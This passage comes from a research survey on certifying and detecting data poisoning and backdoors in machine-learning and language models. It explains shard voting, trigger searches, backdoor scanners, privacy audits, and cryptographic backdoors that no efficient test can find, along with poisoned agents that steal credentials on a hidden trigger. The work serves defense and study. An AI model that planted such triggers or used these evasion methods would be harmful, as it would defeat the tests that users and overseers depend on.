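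The result is called approximate truthfulness because honesty may still be slightly worse than the best strategy. It also means that a contributor gains as little from taking care as from lying. Somebody who answers a thousand questions at random to save time loses at most the same few percent of satisfaction with the model, so a developer who needs careful answers still has to check them or pay for them.

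## What does training on separate shards and voting guarantee?

Under differential privacy, every record can affect the model, and noise hides the effect. A developer can instead train many models, let each record reach only one of them, and have the models vote on every answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, set out the standard version:

1. A fixed rule assigns each record to one of S groups, or shards. The rule uses only the record's own content, so adding or deleting one record never moves another. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by S and took the remainder as the shard number.
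2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard.
3. Every model answers the input, and the most common answer wins. A fixed order of answers breaks ties.

### The certificate

Adding or deleting one record changes one shard, and therefore one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Adding or deleting k records therefore narrows the lead by at most 2k, so the result cannot change if the leading answer is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes.

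Suppose 180 models give one answer and 40 give the next most common one. The lead is 140, which is at least 2k + 1 for any k up to 69. After 69 changes, the vote is at worst 111 to 109. One more change could make it 110 to 110, and the tie-break would decide. Rewriting an existing record counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the new version may be assigned to a different shard.

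The proof requires training to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records in each shard and fix the random seed. The developer can count votes from models trained on whatever data they have, clean or not, and the certificate covers every dataset within k changes of it. If a contributor supplied at most k records, that includes the dataset without them, so the shift at a certified input is exactly 0. This also holds for inputs that contain a trigger, and the developer can count the votes when such an input arrives without knowing the trigger is there.

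Voting gives a certificate only for inputs where the winning answer leads by enough votes. Where the models are almost evenly split, a single record may change the answer, so voting does not limit the pointwise shift. Differential privacy gives a looser limit, but it covers every input in advance.

### How many shards does it take?

The lead in votes can't exceed the number of shards, so certifying an answer against k records takes at least 2k + 1 shards, and with exactly that many, all must agree. Certifying against the 250 documents that planted a trigger in the experiments of Souly and colleagues would therefore take at least 501 shards. Their largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, which would leave about 0.5 billion per shard. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original.

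The proof assumes that one bad record gives the attacker complete control of the model trained on its shard, which is usually far too pessimistic. If each shard's model needed 250 poisoned documents to learn the trigger, an attacker would need about 63,000 documents, placed in the right shards, to win 251 of the 501 votes. This is a long extrapolation, because the smallest model in those experiments had 600 million parameters. But the example illustrates how a vote among shards of a fixed size can tolerate more poison as the corpus grows.

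Levine and Feizi measured, on three image tasks, how much accuracy drops when shards are small. The last column gives the number of records that can be added or deleted while at least half of the test images are still certified to be classified correctly.

| Task | Shards | Records per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood by half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
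| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The vote is much more accurate than the individual models because the models that are wrong tend to make different mistakes. Adding shards raises the maximum certificate, which is half the number of shards, but it also makes the models worse and less likely to agree. On the digits, adding shards helped slightly. On the photographs, going from 50 to 250 shards raised the maximum from 25 to 125 but lowered the typical certificate from 9 to 5.

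### Counting contributors instead of records

The rule that assigns records to shards can use the contributor's identity instead of the record's content. All of a contributor's records then go to the same shard and can change at most one vote. The k in the certificate now counts contributors, and a lead of three votes is enough to protect an answer from any one of them. If one contributor supplied all 155,000 poisoned documents that a 0.1% cap would allow in the 260-billion-token corpus, those documents could still change at most one vote.

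In the running example, three shards are enough to stop the kettle maker from changing the answer to most questions. Suppose that every ordinary record comes from a different person and that each model gives the most common answer in its shard. The ten ordinary records about a question fall into random shards, and 94.8% of questions have at least one in each of the three. The kettle maker's 1,000 records all go to one shard, so the vote on these questions is at worst two to one against the kettle maker, whose shift falls from 99% to 0. If the content of each record had determined its shard, about 333 of the kettle maker's records would have landed in each one, and the kettle maker's answer would have won all three votes.

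As with differential privacy, the developer has to know who the contributors are, and protecting an answer from someone with ten accounts takes a lead of 21 votes. A large honest contributor also loses influence, because all of their records go to one model and the other models can outvote it on anything that only this contributor reported.

### Getting more out of the same data

The basic certificate assumes that every changed record takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) tightens this bound by letting shards overlap. For example, instead of 50 separate shards, the method could cut the data into 1,600 small parts and build 1,600 training sets of 32 parts each. Each set would still hold a fiftieth of the data, and each record would still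 reach a fiftieth of the models, or 32 votes.

The gain comes from checking how those 32 models vote. Capturing a model cuts the lead by two votes if the model was voting for the leader, one if it was voting for a third answer, and none if it was already voting for the runner-up. Suppose a poisoned record, placed where it does the most damage, reaches 24 models that vote for the leader and 8 that already vote for the runner-up. It can then cut the lead by at most 48 votes, instead of the 64 used in the basic certificate. A lead of 650 votes therefore withstands 13 changed records instead of 10.

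In tests, Finite Aggregation raised the fraction of images certifiably classified correctly by up to 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on photographs and 4.77 on traffic signs, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. The largest gains came from giving each record to 16 or 32 models, which takes 16 or 32 times as much computation for training.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) changes the voting but not the training. In an ordinary vote, a model that picks neither of the two most popular answers has no effect on the gap between them. Since each model scores every possible answer, the developer can hold a second round in which each model votes for whichever of the top two it scores higher.

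Suppose 100 models label a photograph. Forty choose cat, 20 choose dog, 15 choose fox, and the other 25 choose various other animals. Cat's 20-vote lead certifies the answer against 9 changed records. In the second round, suppose 30 of the 40 models that chose neither cat nor dog prefer cat to dog. Cat then wins by 70 to 30, which certifies the answer against 19 changed records.

The certificate has to account for more than the second-round figure, because an attacker has other ways to win. They could push both dog and fox above cat in the first round, which takes at least 15 changes here, or get fox into the second round in place of dog and try to beat cat there. The certificate is the smallest number of changes across all the ways to win, which is 14 if fox would do no better than dog against cat.

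With overlapping shards, the run-off improved results by up to 4.79 points on digits, 4.73 on photographs and 3.54 on traffic signs. With ordinary separate shards, it sometimes beat Finite Aggregation using about a thirty-second of the training compute. Clean accuracy can fall slightly, because a model's ranking of two answers below its top one is less reliable than its top answer.

### Certified fraction and certified accuracy

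All of these gains are in the certified fraction, the share of test inputs that the vote answers correctly and with a certificate. Under this measure, the attacker can use the whole budget on each input separately, as in the targeted shift. Certified accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the whole test set that any single set of changes could cause, so it corresponds to the average shift. Wang and colleagues give an example with two test inputs. If the attacker's budget is enough to flip either answer but not both at once, the certified fraction is 0% and the certified accuracy is 50%.

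They also computed both measures for one added or deleted record. These are the results for ordinary separate shards:

| Task and number of shards | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Certified fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 | 95.75% | 95.71% | 95.71% |
| Photographs, 50 | 70.15% | 68.79% | 67.85% |
| Photographs, 250 | 55.84% | 55.19% | 54.82% |
| Traffic signs, 50 | 88.80% | 87.99% | 87.61% |
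| Traffic signs, 100 | 55.56% | 53.96% | 53.26% |

On the photographs with 50 shards, a record chosen separately for each image lowers accuracy by at most 2.30 points, and a single record used for all images lowers it by at most 1.36. The largest gap between these two limits in any of the tests, including those with overlapping shards, was 0.96 points. That is much smaller than the gap in the running example, where the targeted shift was about a thousand times the largest average shift.

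The gap between the two measures is small partly because the certificate assumes that one bad record gives the attacker control of a whole model. The attacker then controls that model's vote on every input, even when targeting only one image. A real poisoned record would rarely do so much damage, and the true average loss is probably well below the certified one. Certified accuracy also takes a lot of computation, and these figures cover only one changed record. When the attacker can change more records, the two measures can be much further apart, as they are for generated text.

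### Certificates for generated text

A classifier chooses from a short list, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different replies of 100 tokens. Models trained on different shards would rarely write the same reply, so no complete reply would win the vote by much. The models can vote on one token at a time instead, but then the earlier proof no longer covers the whole reply.

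*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains that a certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four are fixed. Suppose the vote on the fifth token withstands 69 changed records but the vote on the first withstands only 10. An attacker who changes 11 records may alter the first token. Every model then continues from a different opening, so the certificate for the fifth token no longer applies.

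They solve this by taking the smallest certificate among all the tokens so far, which here is 10. An attacker who changes at most 10 records can't alter the first token, so the second vote follows the same opening and its certificate is valid. The same argument applies to each later token in the reply.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two things a developer might want to certify:

- Stability means that no token of the reply changes. This matters for a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of a chemical and heat it to 60°C, where any different figure could be a serious error.
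- Validity means that the attacker can't bring about a particular harmful output. Advice on cleaning a kitchen counter can begin with "You" or "To" without any harm, as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

Validity is easier to certify than stability, particularly when there are many acceptable wordings. Suppose 100 models split their votes evenly over ten harmless openings. The vote is tied, so one changed record can alter the opening and the stability certificate is 0. A harmful opening that starts with no votes must get more votes than each of the ten to win. Nine captured models give it nine votes, but the other 91 models leave at least one harmless opening with ten or more, so the validity certificate is 9. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm generalizes this calculation by repeatedly moving votes to the target from whichever answers are currently ahead.

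Researchers tested this guarantee on an agent that has to choose the right one of 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. To make the agent call a different tool on the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 records, or about 0.5% of the data. The maximum possible is about 250, so the models were almost unanimous on at least half of the requests. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, and the guarantee covers its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

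Stability was much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preference data into 20 shards and used it to align three models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. With run-off voting, an average of 8 tokens at the start of a reply were certifiably stable against one changed record, and about one token was stable against nine changed records.

The validity results for the same models depend heavily on the kind of guarantee. When each prompt was certified separately, an attacker who changed nine records provably could not make the model produce the first token of a harmful reply on 26% to 55% of prompts. Ghitu and Wicker also computed a collective certificate over batches of 100 prompts, where one set of changes has to work for all of them, and this gave 93% to 99%. Their headline figure of over 90% is the collective one. It offers little to a user whose own prompt is the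 target, because the attacker can use every allowed change on that prompt. The printed formula for the collective certificate also restricts the attacker to models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of the explanation in the text, so the high figures depend on which version their code follows.

Voting also helped against an actual attack with far more poison than the certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They measured how much more often the subject came up than in a cleanly trained model. In the three cases where this difference was largest for a single model, voting among 20 models cut it from 40.5%, 47.0% and 48.9% to 2.9%, 1.9% and 5.7%, respectively. Voting reduced the difference in all 24 comparisons,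 though in some of them the attack had hardly worked on the single model.

No certificate explains this result, because poison on that scale would reach every shard. One likely reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples and trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, which would fit the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Another is that voting suppresses any behaviour that only a minority of the models show. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

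The extra computation is needed mainly when people use the model. Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would keep it at 0.3 seconds but require 500 times the hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers of each model, so that the copies could share the rest of the computation, responses were up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell from 67% to 54% and the median certificate fell from 249 records to 163.

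### What small shards can't learn

Models trained on small shards lose rare facts first. If only m records mention a fact, deleting them removes every trace of it, so no training method can certify the fact against m deletions. Voting has a lower limit because the m records reach at most m shards. The correct answer therefore leads by at most m votes, and the certificate covers at most (m − 1)/2 changes. For example, voting can certify a village history that appears in ten documents against at most four changes.

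The correct answer might not win the vote. With 501 shards, at most ten models were trained on documents about the village, and at least 491 were not. Ten votes may be enough if the other models' guesses are spread over many different answers, but the correct answer loses by a wide margin if those models tend to make the same plausible mistake or all reply that they don't know. To guarantee a majority, the fact has to be in more than half of the shards, which takes about 350 documents if they are assigned at random.

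Larger certificates can be a sign that the models have learned less. When Ghitu and Wicker had the models vote on phrases of five tokens, later phrases in a reply were more robust than earlier ones. Many of the replies had collapsed into a stock refusal, which the models could easily agree on. Ghitu and Wicker say the problem gets worse as the number of shards grows and each holds less data.

A developer can avoid some of the loss in accuracy by sharing data they trust among all the models. Levine and Feizi tried this for an attacker who can change labels but not images. Every model learned general features from all the images, but used only the labels in its own shard. On the photographs with 1,000 shards, the vote's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 89.0%, and for half of the images, changing 392 labels could not change the vote's result. Ghitu and Wicker's agents also benefit from sharing, because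 each starts from the same pretrained model and is then fine-tuned on its own 100 examples. But the certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data. A trigger planted in the shared model would be present in all 500 copies, so they would all vote for the planted behaviour.

### Bounding every model that training could produce

Another method keeps the data together and calculates how far poisoned records could push an ordinary training run. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, starting from the same value. At each training step, they do the following:

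1. For every example in the batch, they calculate the range its gradient could have if the parameters were anywhere between their current limits.
2. They assume that the attacker replaces the n examples that would do the most damage.
3. They move the lower and upper limits by the most extreme steps that could result.

At the end of training, every model that the attacker could have produced lies between the limits. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the leading answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer. If an attacker can insert arbitrary records, the developer also has to clip gradients, because without clipping one record could push the limits arbitrarily far apart.

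Suppose clipping keeps every entry of a gradient between −1 and 1, the batch has 10,000 examples, the attacker controls 100 of them, and the learning rate is 0.02. The attacker can then move a parameter by up to 0.02 × 100 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.0004 in either direction in one step. Over 1,000 steps, these shifts can add up to 0.4. The true range is wider because the clean examples' gradients also become uncertain as the range of possible parameter values grows. The method counts the attacker's records per batch, so it treats an attacker with 100 records in the whole dataset as though all 100 were in every batch.

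This typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and needs only one model. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small network to distinguish normal from abnormal retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. The attacker could change only the labels of scans showing one rare condition, which made up half of each batch. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch.

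The limits widen quickly in larger models and longer training runs. In the paper's comparison on handwritten digits with altered labels, the method never did better than voting among 3,000 models. The calculation also assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no actual set of poisoned records could achieve.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) get tighter limits in *Abstract Gradient Training* by writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem and solving for the worst case. In its exact form, the problem contains a copy of every parameter for every training step, so a model with a billion parameters and 100,000 steps would need 100 trillion parameter copies. The exact form also excludes the −ln p loss that language models use, though approximations are possible. Solving for a few steps at a time takes less computation but gives looser limits.

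They suggest combining this approach with voting. If a model's answer provably survives r changed records in its own shard, an attacker must change at least r + 1 records there to change its vote. A lead of 2k + 1 votes then withstands (k + 1)(r + 1) − 1 changed records instead of k. With r = 9, protecting an answer from 250 changed records would take 51 shards instead of 501, and each shard of the 260-billion-token corpus would hold about 5 billion tokens instead of half a billion. Getting r above zero is difficult for a language model because the limits spread so quickly.

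## Can the largest shift be measured on a finished model?

Developers can limit a contributor's influence by building clipping, noise or voting into training, but most models are trained without them. Someone who receives such a model can test it only by querying it and, if they have the weights, examining its internals. These tests can show that the shift is large at some input, but for a large model, no known test can show that it is small at every input.

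### Sampled inputs

Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random from ordinary use and sees no bad answers. If the model gives bad answers at a rate r, the chance of this is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). That chance drops below 5% once rn exceeds ln 20, about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that r is below 3/n. After 10,000 good answers this upper bound is 0.03%, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million good answers.

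The limit applies to the average over the inputs the tester draws from, not to any particular input. If a trigger appears in one prompt in ten billion and the model misbehaves every time, r is only one in ten billion. The test will almost certainly find nothing, although the pointwise shift on those prompts is close to 100%.

Searching for the trigger by trying random phrases is impractical. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, and only one of them matches a three-token trigger. Testing them all at a million phrases a second would take about 250 years, and each further token in the trigger would multiply that by 200,000.

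Benchmarks have the same weakness. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their credential-stealing agents with one trained without the poisoned examples, using four standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety. On the truthfulness test, the poisoned and clean 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On a safety test, the poisoned models scored higher. The only sizeable gap was on one bias test at one model size, and it could have been run-to-run variation.

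Sampling can expose a backdoor that leaks, meaning it sometimes fires without its trigger. Raising a model's temperature, a setting that spreads probability towards less likely tokens, made the poisoned agents send the credentials on 2–4% of requests without the trigger, up from at most 0.6%. At 2%, a hundred requests have an 87% chance of exposing the behaviour. The clean agents never did it in 12,000 trials. However, Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the malicious command because they had written it, and they have not tested the method on others. Their agents had also seen about as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and extra clean data made the agents leak much less. One contributor's examples would be a far smaller share of the training data, so we should expect less leakage.

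### Retraining without the contributor

A developer who still has the training data can train again without the contributor's records and compare the two models. This follows the definition of the shift directly, but the developer has to choose which inputs to compare them on. The poisoned agents sent the credentials almost only on requests dated 2026, so a developer who compared them with the clean agent only on requests with earlier dates would have found almost no sign of the backdoor.

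Two models can also disagree because training is random. In an extreme case from *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers with a random first layer. Two clean models with separately drawn first layers gave unrelated answers to individual inputs. Comparing one model trained with the contributor's data and one trained without it would therefore have suggested a large influence even if the contributor had none.

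The remedy is to train many models with the contributor and many without, then compare how often each answer appears. With R models in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is up to about 1.4/√R. Measuring a shift to within 10 percentage points can therefore take about 200 models per group, and measuring it to within 1 point can take about 20,000.

A planted behaviour that never appears otherwise is much easier to notice, but its size is still uncertain. Four agents that differed only in their random seed had an average success rate of 78%, but a single training run could have produced anything from 23% to nearly 100%. The average describes the training procedure, whereas users of a finished model are exposed to whatever its particular run produced.

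Pallakonda and colleagues also compared weights, which requires no guess about the trigger. For each model, they measured the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of its weights and that of the original model's weights. This gap was 2.2 times as large in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in the clean one, and 1.5 times as large at 8 billion. The test needs a clean model trained with the same recipe, and a larger gap can be grounds for suspicion but doesn't reveal what the model does or when. In a large pretraining corpus, 250 poisoned documents would probably not stand out so clearly.

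### Searching for a trigger

Instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up, a tester can search for one. The usual method needs a score for how safe an answer is. The search program looks for a string t that, when added to many different prompts q, makes the answers as unsafe as possible:

> choose t to minimise the average, over prompts q, of safety(model's answer to q followed by t)

One approach starts from random tokens, replaces one at a time and keeps any change that lowers the average. Another uses gradients to estimate which replacements are worth trying.

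Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, describe a contest to do this. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five models with 7 billion parameters. Each trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Entrants knew that the triggers existed and what they did, and they received a scoring model. They had to submit strings of 5 to 15 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Twelve teams submitted valid entries, and the organisers added up each team's average safety scores on the five models:

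| Strings used | Total score (lower is less safe) | Share of the planted triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Planted triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First-placed team | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second-placed team | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third-placed team | −20.4 | 65% |
| Ninth-placed team | 4.0 | 16% |

The second-placed team recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly, and another trigger except for its final exclamation mark. The top two teams relied on several models made from the same original. Training on a trigger moves the vectors that represent its tokens, so they looked for the tokens whose vectors differed most between models. For four of the five models, this cut the first-placed team's list of candidate tokens from 32,001 to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues say that a real defender is unlikely to have such a set of models. They had also poisoned 25% of the training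 data to make the backdoors strong, far more than any sensible cap on one contributor's share of the data would allow.

A harmful string may not reveal the contributor's influence, because some strings might work just as well on a model that had never seen the poison. On the fourth model, the winning team's string produced less safe answers than the planted trigger, though the two shared no tokens. On the first model, even random strings cut the average safety score from 2.78 to −0.50. A string gives a lower bound on the shift only to the extent that a model trained without the contributor would behave differently on it.

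A trigger is harder to find when it is a subject, because a subject can be worded in many ways. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025, assuming that the tester already knows the bad behaviour. They looked for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then used a tool that splits the activity into labelled components to see which subject each change resembled. This worked on three toy models, including one that refused to answer when a prompt mentioned fruit. In a blind trial, one researcher identified a trigger that another had built, a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

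Their methods failed in more realistic settings. One model was trained on invented documents warning people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. The search found changes that made the model give the warning, but nothing that pointed to peanuts. Methods that did not use the bad output as a target failed even on the fruit model.

### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Two detectors from 2026 assume that the tester knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned examples. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, works in four steps:

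1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It extracts the strings that recur most in this text.
3. It tests each candidate on ordinary prompts for three signs of a trigger. The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the candidate, the output becomes less varied, and the output differs sharply from what the model writes without the candidate.
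4. It ranks the candidates by a combined score.

The scanner may need to find only part of the trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. A tester could find such a backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary, so the figure of one in 8 × 10¹⁵ applies only to triggers that need an exact match. Other models were less sensitive to fragments, and similar phrases almost stopped activating the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted after the model was trained further on clean data.

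The scanner gave no false alarms on 13 clean models and found working triggers for most of the models trained to write insecure code, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, and that the method has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the poison entered during fine-tuning. A model may leak less of the poison if it came from a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus.

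The other detector doesn't depend on memorised examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the fine-tuned model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. Any prompt on which the two models still differ strongly is suspicious.

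They tried this on eight models with backdoors, ranking 518 groups of ten prompts by the difference. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The prompts were the same for every model, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to a trigger.

The signal weakens quickly away from the trigger. One model responded with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts expressing that love scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while near misses scored only 3.7 above. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have only near misses to work with. The scores also measure differences in internal activity, which don't convert into a shift in the answers.

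A search that finds a working trigger gives a lower bound on the pointwise shift, and a certificate, such as one from voting, gives an upper bound. If the search finds nothing and there is no certificate, the shift could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

### Testing a privacy guarantee with planted data

Differential privacy provides an upper bound, which researchers can compare with the strongest attack they can build. In Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, the attack is a set of k planted records. The researchers train many models with the records and many without, and apply a test that tries to tell which is which. If the test flags a fraction a of the models trained with the records and a fraction b of the others, group privacy requires a ≤ e^(kε)·b when δ is 0. Therefore

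> ε ≥ ln(a/b) / k

To allow for chance, the method replaces a with a low estimate and b with a high one, so that the result holds with 99% confidence. With 500 models on each side, even a perfect test gives estimates of only a = 0.989 and b = 0.011, so the method cannot show that ε is above about 4.5. Choosing the test's threshold took another 500 models of each kind.

Ordinary backdoors, such as a white square in the corner of a picture, gave weak results because clipping shortened their gradients. Even with clipping and no noise, the bound on a set of clothing photographs was at most 0.11. Jagielski and colleagues got stronger results by placing the planted records in the direction in which ordinary data vary least, where a small change is easier to detect. Flynn and colleagues found the most effective triggers in the same kind of direction.

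A small network trained on shopping records had a proven ε of 4 and a measured lower bound on ε of 0.46. An earlier method, which guesses whether a given record was in the training data, gave a lower bound of 0.04. The proof limits the shift from a single record to about 96%. The 0.46 measurement implies that no proof of this kind could bring that limit below about 23%, so the true limit is somewhere between the two.

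A low measurement is poor evidence that a contributor has little influence. These are results for small networks trained on the clothing photographs, all with the same clipping length:

| Proven ε | Measured lower bound, same starting parameters every time | Measured lower bound, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| No noise, so no limit | 4.54 | 0.42 |

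With random starting parameters, a procedure with no privacy guarantee had a measured value of 0.42, which could easily be mistaken for strong privacy. The random start may hide the planted records or only defeat this particular attack, and we can't tell which from the measurement. The method also tests a training procedure by running it thousands of times, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

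### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches can't fully solve the problem, at least when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, without the bank finding out. The paper examines what the bank could detect using any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

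If the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers (black-box access), the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These functions make digital signatures possible, where a secret key signs a message and a public key checks the signature. The company builds this check into the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and the insignificant digits as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants.

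Without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An efficient search would therefore find no difference, even though the altered classifier can give the wrong answer on a modified version of every application. This holds even if the bank can read the weights, because it might notice the signature check and conclude that there is a backdoor, but still couldn't trigger it.

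White-box undetectability is stronger. The bank sees all the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for a method called random Fourier features, where the answer to an input x is

> sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The vectors gᵢ and numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The company draws the vectors from a distribution that looks like an ordinary bell curve but depends on a secret direction, the key. Each product gᵢ·key is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding half a turn to a cosine's angle reverses its sign, so adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every term in the sum and therefore of the answer.

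Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is at least as hard as certain problems that involve finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer, using a different assumption.

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier version with ordinary scientific software. Their backdoored classifier was 68.8% accurate, against 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the key reversed 86.9% of its answers, and 99.9% after they tightened one parameter. Six statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no significant difference from a clean model. However, a random fake key also reversed about 49% of the answers, so this classifier was already very sensitive to such changes. Collins and colleagues don't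 claim that detection is hard at the size they tested, at most 128 input dimensions, because the theory concerns what happens as the dimensions grow.

The white-box proof requires a random layer that stays fixed, so it does not extend to ordinary training, which normally adjusts every layer. Whether such a backdoor can survive further training is an open question. The signature backdoor can survive it, but a tester with the weights might see the signature check.

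Both constructions also require control of training, or at least of its random numbers, but a contributor controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data alone would not give white-box undetectability, because existing tests are designed to detect the traces that poisoned examples leave in a model's internal representations. No theorem shows that a contributor's trigger must stay hidden from someone with the weights and the data, but none of the searches described here is guaranteed to find it.

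Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. The company would prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, using random numbers it could not choose. This would stop a dishonest company from tampering with the training, but a contributor could still poison the model, because the poisoned records would be part of the agreed data.
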